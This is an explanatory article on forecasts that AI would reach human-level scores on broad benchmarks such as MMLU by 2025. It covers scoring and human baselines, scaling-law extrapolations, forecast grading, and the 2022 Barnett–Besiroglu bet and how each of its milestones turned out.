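# Human-Level AI Benchmark Performance by 2025, and Why Forecasters Underestimated Progress

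## What does it mean for AI to reach human level on a broad benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with each other and, when people have done the same tasks, with people. Broad benchmarks cover many subjects or many kinds of task. In 2022 and 2023, some researchers and forecasters expected AI to score at human level across a broad set of these tests by about 2025. Others expected slower progress, and a few people bet money on the question. People often call this milestone "weak AGI" (AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence"). It requires one AI system to match ordinary educated people on a broad set of tests, but the system need not be able to do most jobs.

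Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, bet on the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* and at one point put the chance at 29%. When the market opened, the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first "weakly general" AI system would arrive on 18 October 2025. The Metaculus question names four specific tests. The Manifold market's creator promised to settle the bet by whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had been reached. One commenter refused to trade, saying that industry experts are biased. Another bet against it, partly because a single "unified system" had to do everything. Both doubts were about what would count as success, which people can dispute even when they agree on every test score.

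### How a benchmark produces a score

Several of the disputed forecasts concern MMLU, a test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, which students collected by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. They cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to law, marketing and professional medicine, with at least 100 test questions in each. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

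To run the test, a researcher gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, then the new question and the word "Answer:". In the original procedure, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability. The score is the percentage of answers that match the key. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, scored 43.9%. Its smaller versions did about as well as guessing.

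Small choices in this procedure change the score. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, note that Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with the plain five examples. When they ran many models through one standard set of prompts, GPT-4 scored 82.4%, compared with the 86.4% OpenAI had reported, while some other models scored close to their reported results. Researchers use the term elicitation for the prompting, tools, sampling or further training that brings out what a model can already do. Because a score depends on both the model and the elicitation method, a forecast of "the best score by June" has to specify which methods count.

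### Which humans?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human reference points for MMLU. Untrained workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists would score 89.8%, without having any group take the whole test. They used the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam (about 87% for the medical licensing questions) and made an educated guess where no such figure existed. The estimate therefore describes a panel of strong candidates, each answering in their own field, and almost certainly no single person could match it across all 57 subjects.

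Because test-takers can guess, raw percentages understate the differences in how much they know. Suppose a test-taker knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. The expected score is then k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (score − 0.25)/0.75. Real test-takers can often rule out an option or two, so k is only a rough guide, but it reflects differences in knowledge better than the raw score does.

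| Test-taker on MMLU | Score | Implied share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guesser | 25% | 0% |
| Untrained crowd workers | 34.5% | 13% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 25% |
| A hypothetical model | 60% | 47% |
| Estimated specialists | 89.8% | 86% |

The hypothetical model at 60% is well above human level if "human" means the crowd workers and well below it if "human" means the specialists. Whether Gemini Ultra exceeded the specialist estimate depended only on the prompt. It scored 90.04% with one prompt, just above the estimate, and 83.7% with another, six points below it.

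Neither figure measures the ordinary educated adult, the natural comparison for weak AGI. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose using a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school as the baseline. The adults would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The AI's result would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms, which is more informative than a pass or fail against a single average.

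Few benchmarks have a human baseline this careful, and many have none. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text together. Only 49 report a human baseline, and only one states how much time the human participants had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had, including the field of expertise of anyone described as an expert. The field matters because a chemist answering virology questions may perform more like a crowd worker than a specialist.

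### Four readings of "human level"

The weakest version of the claim is that an AI's average score beats the average person's. If crowd workers represent the average person, this had already happened on MMLU in 2020. In the paper that introduced the test, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 43.9% and crowd workers scored 34.5%, but they stressed that the best models fell short of expert accuracy on all 57 subjects.

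A stricter definition compares the AI's average score with that of specialists, which is roughly 90% on MMLU. This standard is reasonable for a test of professional knowledge, though it is higher than the one for weak AGI.

One can also require the system to reach the threshold on every subtask. An average can hide weak subjects. A system that scored 90% on fifty subjects and 40% on the other seven would still average about 84%. GPT-3's scores were similarly uneven, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, hardly better than guessing. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used the every-subject standard when they offered a public bet against fast progress in 2022. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, the condition for MMLU was an accuracy above 80% on each task. Burnell and colleagues describe a similar standard, in which a system scores above the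 human median on all ten of the mental faculties they list, such as memory, attention and reasoning. Well under half of people would meet it, because half fall below the median on any one faculty and they are not the same people each time.

The remaining version requires a single system to do all of it. Barnett and Besiroglu did not require this; their wording allowed "a model/ensemble of models". Tables of record scores can also combine results from different systems. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores, gives an example in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). In June 2023, GPT-4 itself held the record on MMLU, while a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics held the record on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. These records alone don't show whether one system could achieve both high scores.

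Depending on how these choices are combined, "AI will reach human level on broad benchmarks by 2025" can be a claim that came true in 2020 or a very demanding one. The definition of weak AGI uses a single system and a broad set of tests, and compares the system with ordinary educated people.

Doing most jobs is a much harder target for AI than reaching human level on a broad benchmark. The survey term "high-level machine intelligence" sets an even higher bar. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* uses it to mean unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When Barnett revised his views after the bet, he gave separate median dates of 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams and 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition.

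### How to read and judge a forecast

A forecast of a date or a score is a probability distribution, but people tend to quote only the median. In 2025 the community forecast on Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) had a median of 16 April 2027, meaning that the crowd thought the event equally likely to come before or after that day. The middle half of the distribution ran from 10 January 2026 to 19 May 2030, with a quarter of the probability before that range. A reader who saw only "2027" might conclude that the crowd had ruled out 2025, when it gave that outcome nearly one chance in four. The distribution was also skewed toward later dates. Its middle half extended from 15 months before the median to 37 months after it, and 2.2% of the probability lay beyond the year 2200.

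Once a result is known, a forecast can be judged by the percentile of its distribution at which the result fell. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores of June 2023. The results fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles respectively, close enough to his medians that neither should have surprised him. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that paid forecasters on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, predicted 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022, and the result was 68%. This eleven-point miss was significant because their distribution was narrow, which put 68% far out in its tail. The distribution may have been narrow partly because the website limited how much spread a forecaster could enter.

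Forecasts on yes-or-no questions are commonly graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better. The 29% on the Manifold market would score 0.08 if the answer were no and 0.50 if it were yes, while someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. For dates and test scores, a continuous version averages the Brier score over every possible threshold (above 60% or not, above 61% or not, and so on). Luck affects all such scores. Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus found that the site's community averaged 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. When they simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd facing the same questions, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

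Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that over many forecasts about 90% of results land inside the 90% intervals. Steinhardt observes that most novices draw their intervals too narrow. Forecasts can also be biased, meaning that they err consistently to one side. Epidemiologists, who judge long runs of forecasts, measure calibration and bias separately. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) do so for Ebola in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, and also measure sharpness, which is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* gives a formula for bias that, for a continuous quantity such as a test score, reduces to 1 − 2p, where p is the probability the forecast placed at or below the actual result. Bias is 0 if the result hit the median,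 −1 if the forecast lay entirely below the result, and +1 if it lay entirely above. Steinhardt's two forecasts score +0.18 for MATH and −0.32 for MMLU, and their average of −0.07 gives no sign of bias in either direction.

One surprising result is weak evidence of bias, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see one result in twenty land above their 95th percentile. Showing bias requires many questions, with most results falling on the same side of the median forecast, and the imbalance is often smaller than people remember. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared experts' median dates for a set of AI milestones with what happened and counted six errors in each direction. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people forecast where five technical benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. Four of the five results came in above the median forecast, two of them by no more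 than about a point. Five tosses of a fair coin give four or more heads about 19% of the time, so this apparent lean towards pessimism could be chance.

The coin comparison also assumes that the forecasting questions are independent, but questions about AI benchmarks seldom are. Both of the June 2023 records that Steinhardt checked relied on GPT-4. One unexpectedly good model can raise scores on a dozen tests in the same month, so a forecaster who guessed too low on all twelve may have made only one mistake. If results keep exceeding forecasts year after year, with new models and forecasters who have seen the earlier misses, luck becomes a much less likely explanation.

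## Why did some people expect it by 2025?

The case for an early date rested mostly on how predictably language models improve. These models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and their loss measures how badly they predict it. Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), text, and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training). Researchers call the formulas fitted to this trend scaling laws. If test scores rise as steadily as loss falls, a forecaster can estimate how much compute a human-level score would take, and then ask when a developer will use that much.

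### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) did this calculation with GPT-3. OpenAI had trained eight versions of the model, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and had published their scores on 11 categories of test, including translation, common sense, reading comprehension and arithmetic. The prompts included at most 100 solved examples, and the models had no extra training for the tests.

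Finnveden first rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. Nobody knew the best possible result for most of the tests, so where a human score existed he set the maximum about 5% above it, and for translation he more or less guessed.

He then plotted each category against the logarithm of the model's loss rather than the more obvious choice, model size. OpenAI had trained all eight versions on the same 300 billion tokens, which by the scaling laws of the time was far more text than the small versions needed. The small versions therefore did well for their size, so plotting against size would have understated how much a larger model gains.

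Through these points he fitted a straight line and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, climbs through the middle and levels off near 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x rises as the loss falls, m is the value of x at which the model gets half the available score, and k sets the steepness. Finnveden suspected that the straight line would pass 90% too early, because scores tend to rise more slowly near the top. He preferred the sigmoid, though he thought it was more likely to predict progress that was too slow than too fast, since the measured points still looked straight. A few categories fitted badly. Scores for arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat in the smaller models and then jumped, so he drew no straight line for them. He drew no curve at all for ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models.

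The last step was to calculate how much compute it would take to reach a given loss. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published that year relates N and D to the loss.

GPT-3 performed about as well as expected from the results of its smaller versions. Near-maximum scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, at a cost of about $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that a model would reach them with 100,000 to 1 million times as much, which would have cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. He estimated that better software and five to ten years of hardware improvements would reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

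Finnveden named no year. If the compute of the largest training runs grows fourfold each year from GPT-3 in mid-2020, it rises by three orders of magnitude by 2025, five by late 2028 and six by 2030. More efficient methods would bring these dates forward, and Finnveden would not have been surprised by a gain of one or two orders of magnitude within five years. By this estimate, 2025 was possible but early.

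The argument depends on loss being a good proxy for test scores, and on scaling laws holding far beyond the range in which anyone had checked them. Finnveden would not have been very impressed by a model that reached human level on one of these tests after special training, because models often exploit statistical quirks in a test. He would have been much more impressed by a single model that matched people on almost all of them from a handful of examples. Such a model would come close to the definition of weak AGI, but his best guess was that it would still be much worse than people at many important tasks and could not automate most of the economy.

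### The models of 2022

In the spring of 2022 three new models persuaded a number of people that the trend was continuing or speeding up.

Chinchilla came first, in March 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of it into size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to check this. In one experiment, they trained models of various sizes at each of nine compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best size and the best amount of text both grew roughly with the square root of compute, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter,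 compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

DeepMind then used the same compute budget as Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion parameters, to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, passing the 63.4% that forecasters had predicted for June 2023 fifteen months early. Because this gain required no additional compute, anyone who had extrapolated from the old scaling laws now had reason to think that progress would be faster than they had forecast.

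The 20-token rule turned out to be narrower than many people thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained largely by the older recipe, followed in April. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that it beat the average person on a set of 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 150 language tasks. Its scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, which they took as a sign that gains from scale had "not yet plateaued". When the prompt showed it how to write out intermediate steps, it also solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions on which children aged 9 to 12 average 60%.

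The same month, Finnveden added PaLM to his old graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), without changing the curves he had fitted to GPT-3. PaLM's average score was on the trend. It did better than expected on SuperGLUE, a standard suite of language tests, and worse on general-knowledge questions and sentence completion. He didn't read much into the match, because the average depended on an arbitrary weighting of the tests. Two years of better methods should also have put PaLM above the curve, so the result was, if anything, slightly disappointing. Finnveden (2023) later added PaLM 2 and GPT-4, and their averages were also close to the trend. GPT-4 provided little evidence, because OpenAI had reported results on only four of his more than twenty benchmarks, and most of those four were nearly solved.

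In the comments under his PaLM post, Finnveden also pointed out that Chinchilla had opposite effects on two popular ways of forecasting. Human level now looked closer to people who extrapolated test scores, since each unit of compute improved performance more. Others relied on a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, which used the size of the human brain to estimate how many parameters an AI would need. Their forecasts moved later, because a model of that size now needed far more text. When Finnveden reran this part of Cotra's calculation with Chinchilla's figures, the median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

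The third model, Gato, appeared in May and was relevant to the demand for a single system. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network to chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They converted all the data, including images and joint movements, into one stream of tokens and trained the network to predict the text and the actions. Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, with 0% set as the score of a random player. It had only 1.2 billion parameters, about 1/450 as many as PaLM, because it had to control a robot in real time. Reed and colleagues expected a larger version to do better, and some readers concluded that a weak general intelligence already existed and only needed scaling up.

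Gato's results support a weaker claim. The "experts" were mostly specialised AI agents, and Gato learned by imitating recordings of them. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, but the agents that produced its training data still outplayed it. Reaching half of an expert's score on a task it has practised is also far from matching educated people on unfamiliar questions.

### The "fire alarm" post

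PaLM appeared within days of several other striking results, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. That week an anonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, posted *It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that funds a good deal of work on AI safety. The writer saw a more than 30% chance that AI systems would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in three to seven years, between April 2025 and April 2029, and urged the movement to switch to campaigning for limits on compute. The economics blog Marginal Revolution brought the argument to a wider audience in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022).

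The post contained no extrapolation. When readers asked what was so alarming, the writer answered that the week's papers had supplied most of the parts for a system like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that could act in the real world, and that many research groups might well combine them within five years. One reader, who worked in machine learning, said that fifteen years earlier they had expected human-level AI in 60 to 90 years. They shortened that estimate to 40 to 60 years after AlphaGo and to 15 to 30 years after GPT-2. By April 2022 they gave an 80% probability that it would arrive in 2 to 15 years.

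One sceptic, who gave AGI less than a 10% chance within ten years, accepted that PaLM meant faster progress in language but doubted that this would carry over to the many fields where data are scarce. Another complained that the post named no event that people could later use to check it. Barnett and Besiroglu replied by offering a bet on specific milestones. Barnett said he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on a handful of benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy, though he later conceded that the trend on MMLU had already pointed to more than 90% within a few years.

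On 10 April the writer retracted the call for an alarm as "rash and ill-conceived" but stood by the probability. Three years later a commenter on the fire-alarm post said the post had been right because the people who disagreed had lost their bets. But those bets were largely about test scores rather than danger, which was the subject of the post.

### From compute to a date

In June 2023, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* applied a more systematic version of Finnveden's method. Epoch collected results on MMLU and BIG-bench from models of 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. To test extrapolation, the researchers fitted a sigmoid to all but the strongest models' results and compared its predictions with the strongest models' scores. Predictions one order of magnitude of compute ahead had an average error of about 6 percentage points on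 overall scores, both for MMLU and for BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder BIG-bench tasks. Errors were larger for predictions further ahead.

Two models can use the same amount of compute and end up with different losses, as Gopher and Chinchilla did. Epoch therefore plotted each model by its scaled compute, which is the compute that would have produced the same loss if the developer had divided it optimally between parameters and text. A badly balanced model has less scaled compute than it used. Epoch projected that BIG-bench scores would pass human level, which it put at 80%, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

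Turning this into a date requires assuming how fast training compute grows. For example, training PaLM, from April 2022, took about 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the target is 24 times that. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, reaching the target takes ln 24 / ln 4, or about 2.3 years, which gives a date in the summer of 2024.

That calculation mixes two scales, because 2.5 × 10²⁴ is the compute PaLM used and the target is in scaled compute. Google trained PaLM on fewer than 1.5 tokens per parameter. A model with a good balance of parameters and training tokens could have matched PaLM's loss with roughly a third of the compute, about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, according to the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. That fraction is approximate because Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* later found that the formula was a poor fit.

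| Starting point, April 2022 | Target | Compute gap | Wait at 4× a year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's actual compute | 6 × 10²⁵ | 24× | 2.3 years | mid-2024 |
| PaLM's scaled compute | 6 × 10²⁵ | 75× | 3.1 years | mid-2025 |
| PaLM's actual compute | 5 × 10²⁶ | 200× | 3.8 years | early 2026 |
| PaLM's scaled compute | 5 × 10²⁶ | 625× | 4.6 years | late 2026 |

Someone who trusted the curve and the growth rate could therefore expect human-level performance by 2025 without assuming any breakthrough. But if compute only doubled each year, even the smallest gap in the table would take until late 2026 to close.

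These dates concern one collection of language tasks. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to predict human-level performance from a model's loss, without any benchmark. Part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove. The rest measures how far the model's output differs from human text. The smaller this difference, the more slowly a judge reading the output gathers evidence, so halving it doubles the number of tokens the judge needs to tell model from human. They argued that if an expert can't tell the two apart over the length of a scientific paper, the model must be about as good as a human at writing one. The method gives an upper limit on the compute required, but an extremely loose one. Nobody had measured how much slower a human judge is than a perfect one, and the resulting range assigned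 meaningful probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used.

### Objections at the time

Some critics expected scores to level off. A reader of the May 2022 LessWrong post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* noted that a score stops rising at the limit of what this type of model can do. This may have happened to PaLM on one task, where its score jumped between the small and medium versions and then stalled well short of 100%. Finnveden could not have detected such a ceiling in advance from his curves, because he had fixed their upper end at the maximum score. PaLM's overall results did not level off, which gave some reason to expect gains from the next model but much less reason to expect them from the one after that.

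A shortage of text was a more concrete worry, and Chinchilla had made it worse. Under the 20-token rule, a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 14 trillion tokens, ten times what Chinchilla had. Finnveden had estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over 1 trillion. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. But they called their assumptions unrealistic because the projection allowed for no major gains in data efficiency, and they gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040. The revised version, *Will we run out of data?* (first posted in 2022), projected instead that developers would use up public human text between 2026 and 2032. It also cites experiments in which repeating text or adding computer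 code made up for losing up to 75% of the text.

The remaining objections were to the curves themselves. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* checked whether tasks that had improved quickly from one model to the next kept improving quickly, and found a correlation of about zero for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Several readers blamed noise, since many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions and a comparison of two models is close to a single observation. The writer replied that noise alone should produce a negative correlation, because a lucky score for the middle model inflates the first gain and shrinks the next. In *Thoughts on Google's PaLM*, a Twitter thread, a critic objected to drawing straight lines through only three data points, one for each size of PaLM.

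Epoch settled part of this dispute with a larger collection of models. Overall scores were fairly predictable, but scores on individual tasks were less so. The prediction error was under 10% for more than half of the tasks and far larger for some. A forecast that AI would reach 80% on average was therefore better supported than one that it would reach 80% on every subject.

Epoch also confirmed that curves fitted only to weak models predict the performance of strong ones poorly. This is because a sigmoid far below its midpoint m is almost exponential, approximately c·e^(k(x − m)), where c is the ceiling at which scores level off. Doubling c and moving m slightly further away can leave this expression unchanged, so forecasters cannot tell from early results whether models will soon stall on a task or master it somewhat later. Most of the GPT-3 versions scored near guessing level on MMLU, and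 a forecaster who had only those scores in 2020 could have fitted curves to them that predicted almost any later performance.

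## What did the 2022 bets test, and who won?

On 9 April 2022, a day before the fire-alarm post was retracted, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett offered to bet up to $1,000 against the post's view of AI progress. They listed seven milestones and bet that at most one would happen by 1 January 2026. A benchmark result would not count if test questions had been in the training data or if the developers had broken the benchmark's original rules.

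| Milestone | Threshold |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Above 80% on every one of the 57 subjects |
| Training run | More than 10³⁰ FLOP, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud rental prices (in 2022 dollars), for a single model |
| MATH | Above 90%, without a calculator or code |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Above 80% on the competition-level problems, with one attempt at each and every test case passed |
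| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, on questions the system had not trained on |
| Dishwashing robot | Washes, unloads and stacks dishes in under 120% of the time a person takes, with an error rate below 1% |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, including mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent |

The bet came in two versions, one for 2026 at even odds and one with a deadline of 1 January 2030 at 3:1 odds in favour of Barnett and Besiroglu. The fire-alarm post's writer thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely, but was still inclined to take the 2026 version. Barnett and Besiroglu settled terms with two other people. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, put up $500 against their $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version.

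### What probabilities made the bet fair?

At even odds, each side of a bet needs a 50% chance of winning to break even on average. In the 2030 version, Barnett and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500, so they needed only a 25% chance, while Helm-Burger needed 75%. Barnett took the bet even though he thought he would probably lose. With a 40% chance of winning, for example, he and Besiroglu would gain 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300 on average.

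Seven unlikely events can easily produce two successes. If the events are independent and each has probability p, the chance of at least two is

1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶

The second term is the chance that none happens, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. The formula gives 42% when p is 20% and 67% when p is 30%. The 2026 bet was fair if each milestone had about a 23% chance of happening by the bet's deadline, and the 2030 bet was fair if each had about a 34% chance. Someone could think every milestone on the list was unlikely and still have good reason to bet against Barnett and Besiroglu.

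Two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI had already estimated the chance of one milestone, an AI winning gold at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano gave it less than 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. If each of the seven milestones had been as unlikely as this one, the chance of AI reaching two or more would have been about 10% on Christiano's figure and 31% on Yudkowsky's.

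The milestones were not independent, though. Larger training runs would help produce better language models, which would help with MMLU, MATH, APPS and the olympiad. Correlation makes successes cluster without changing their expected number. Suppose each milestone has a 60% chance if AI progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each then has a 20% chance overall if the chance of fast progress is one in five, and a 30% chance if it is two in five.

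| Overall chance of each milestone | Two or more, if independent | Two or more, with fast or slow progress | Two or more, if all happen or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 32% | 20% |
| 30% | 67% | 48% | 30% |

At 30% each, the even-odds bet strongly favours Tomás B. if the milestones are independent and slightly favours Barnett and Besiroglu if they are correlated in this way. Correlation therefore helped the sceptics unless the milestones were very unlikely. (Below about 6% each, two successes are more probable if the milestones all stand or fall together than if they are independent.)

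### From the offer to the concessions

Barnett began to doubt the bet within three months. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored just over 50% on MATH, up from a previous best of 6.9%. The jump also surprised the paid forecasters in Steinhardt's contest. Barnett had relied on what other people wrote about MATH, including its creators, who described it as a difficult set of competition problems. When he downloaded it, he found that a large share of the problems were routine, some of them simple enough for Wolfram Alpha, a website that does calculations. He also noticed that the 6.9% came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and that nobody had fine-tuned a larger one. Part of the jump therefore came from using a much stronger model.

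Barnett concluded that MATH was easier than he had believed, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics, and he moved his median date for AGI forward by only a few years. One reader thought he should have moved it further, arguing that if the old record came from such a weak model, much of the ability Minerva revealed had already existed when the two sides made the bet. The reader offered to replace MATH with a milestone Barnett trusted more, but Barnett declined because he knew of no other good dataset. He now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet, exactly the chances at which he would expect to break even on each.

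By November, Barnett expected to lose. In *Updating my AI timelines*, posted that December, he wrote that ChatGPT had convinced him it was easier than he had thought to make language models reason reliably over many steps. He attributed this change of view to his own earlier ignorance, not to any new capability in the model. He had also underestimated the returns to scaling and how quickly large companies might raise their training budgets.

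After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, readers of the bet began saying that the MMLU milestone had been met. Barnett replied that GPT-4's average of 86.4% did not show that it had scored above 80% on every subject. When another reader pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, Barnett answered that the bet required the money to be spent on a single training run. But he added that he was thinking of conceding, because he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

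He conceded on 16 March 2023. He thought he had not yet lost but very probably would, and that any win would probably rest on a technicality. He did not ask Besiroglu to concede too. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, 19 months before AI achieved an olympiad gold medal. The note on their post gives no reason. Both men paid, and one of the winners reserved the option of returning the money "should the world turn out unexpectedly in our favor".

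### Which milestones had AI reached by the deadline?

In his March 2023 retrospective, Barnett went through the milestones one at a time and found poor reasoning behind almost every one. He was surprised that so few people had taken the bet. Traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning, and Barnett commented there that existing trends already implied a loss unless progress slowed a lot. The deadline has since passed, so each milestone can be compared with what happened.

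**MMLU.** Looking back, Barnett thought 80% was a low bar for any one subject, because blind guessing scored more than he had realised. After correcting for guessing, 80% means knowing about 73% of the answers. A reader objected that this would still be hard for most people, given how poorly the crowd workers had done.

Errors in the test made this milestone extremely hard to reach, although it had looked like the easiest of the seven. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but they found errors in 57% of the virology sample. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the virology questions, so a model that answered every question correctly could score no more than about 70% on the subject. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the virology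 sample, and between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. Even with the faulty questions removed, none of the ten exceeded 77% on professional law. Models that averaged well above 80% therefore did not satisfy the bet, and a model that passed 80% on virology would probably have done so by memorising wrong answers.

**The training run.** Barnett calculated that he would easily lose this one if compute kept doubling every six months. Starting from PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, training runs growing at that rate would not hit the 10³⁰ FLOP limit until 2031, so only the $1 billion limit was within reach. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $490 million at a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. The same run would have cost $1 billion only at a price above $4 an hour, and more after adjusting for inflation. The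 terms specified the cheapest rate among Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which could have led to an argument over the exact figure.

The milestone was almost certainly not met by the deadline. Companies were already spending billions on research computing, but most of that went to experiments and other work that the bet did not count. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of all its released models. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier* uses a different method, spreading the cost of the hardware over its life, and still shows the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026.

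**MATH.** By 2023 Barnett estimated that about 80% of the problems needed no real mathematical insight, so basic competence would be enough to pass 90%. Models went on to score well above that threshold. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a score of 97.3% on MATH-500, a standard sample of 500 problems from the test, and describes its model as level with OpenAI's o1 in math.

An opponent could still have disputed this on the grounds of contamination, meaning that the training data contained test questions. In 2024 one reader of the bet cited a study in which models did worse on MATH problems with altered numbers. Another replied that altering the numbers can make a problem harder for anyone, and that the study had not tested people on the new versions. When researchers wrote new problems designed to match the difficulty of GSM8K, a grade-school math test, the GPT and Claude models did almost as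 well on them as on the originals. Contamination probably explains little of the high MATH scores, but the bet's terms excluded any result from a model that had trained on test questions, however small the effect.

**APPS.** Barnett had missed a flaw that DeepMind exposed in its paper on AlphaCode, a program for competitive coding. The test cases were so weak that incorrect programs could pass them all. This made the milestone easier than he had intended, but developers moved on to other coding tests. *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, reports results on Aider and SWE-bench Verified. No widely cited score shows whether a model passed 80% on the competition-level APPS problems under the bet's rules. In 2023, Barnett had said on Manifold that he might still win if people stopped publishing results on the chosen benchmarks.

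Barnett came to suspect that Christiano, a former contestant, had exaggerated how hard it is to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the July 2025 olympiad, five months before the deadline.

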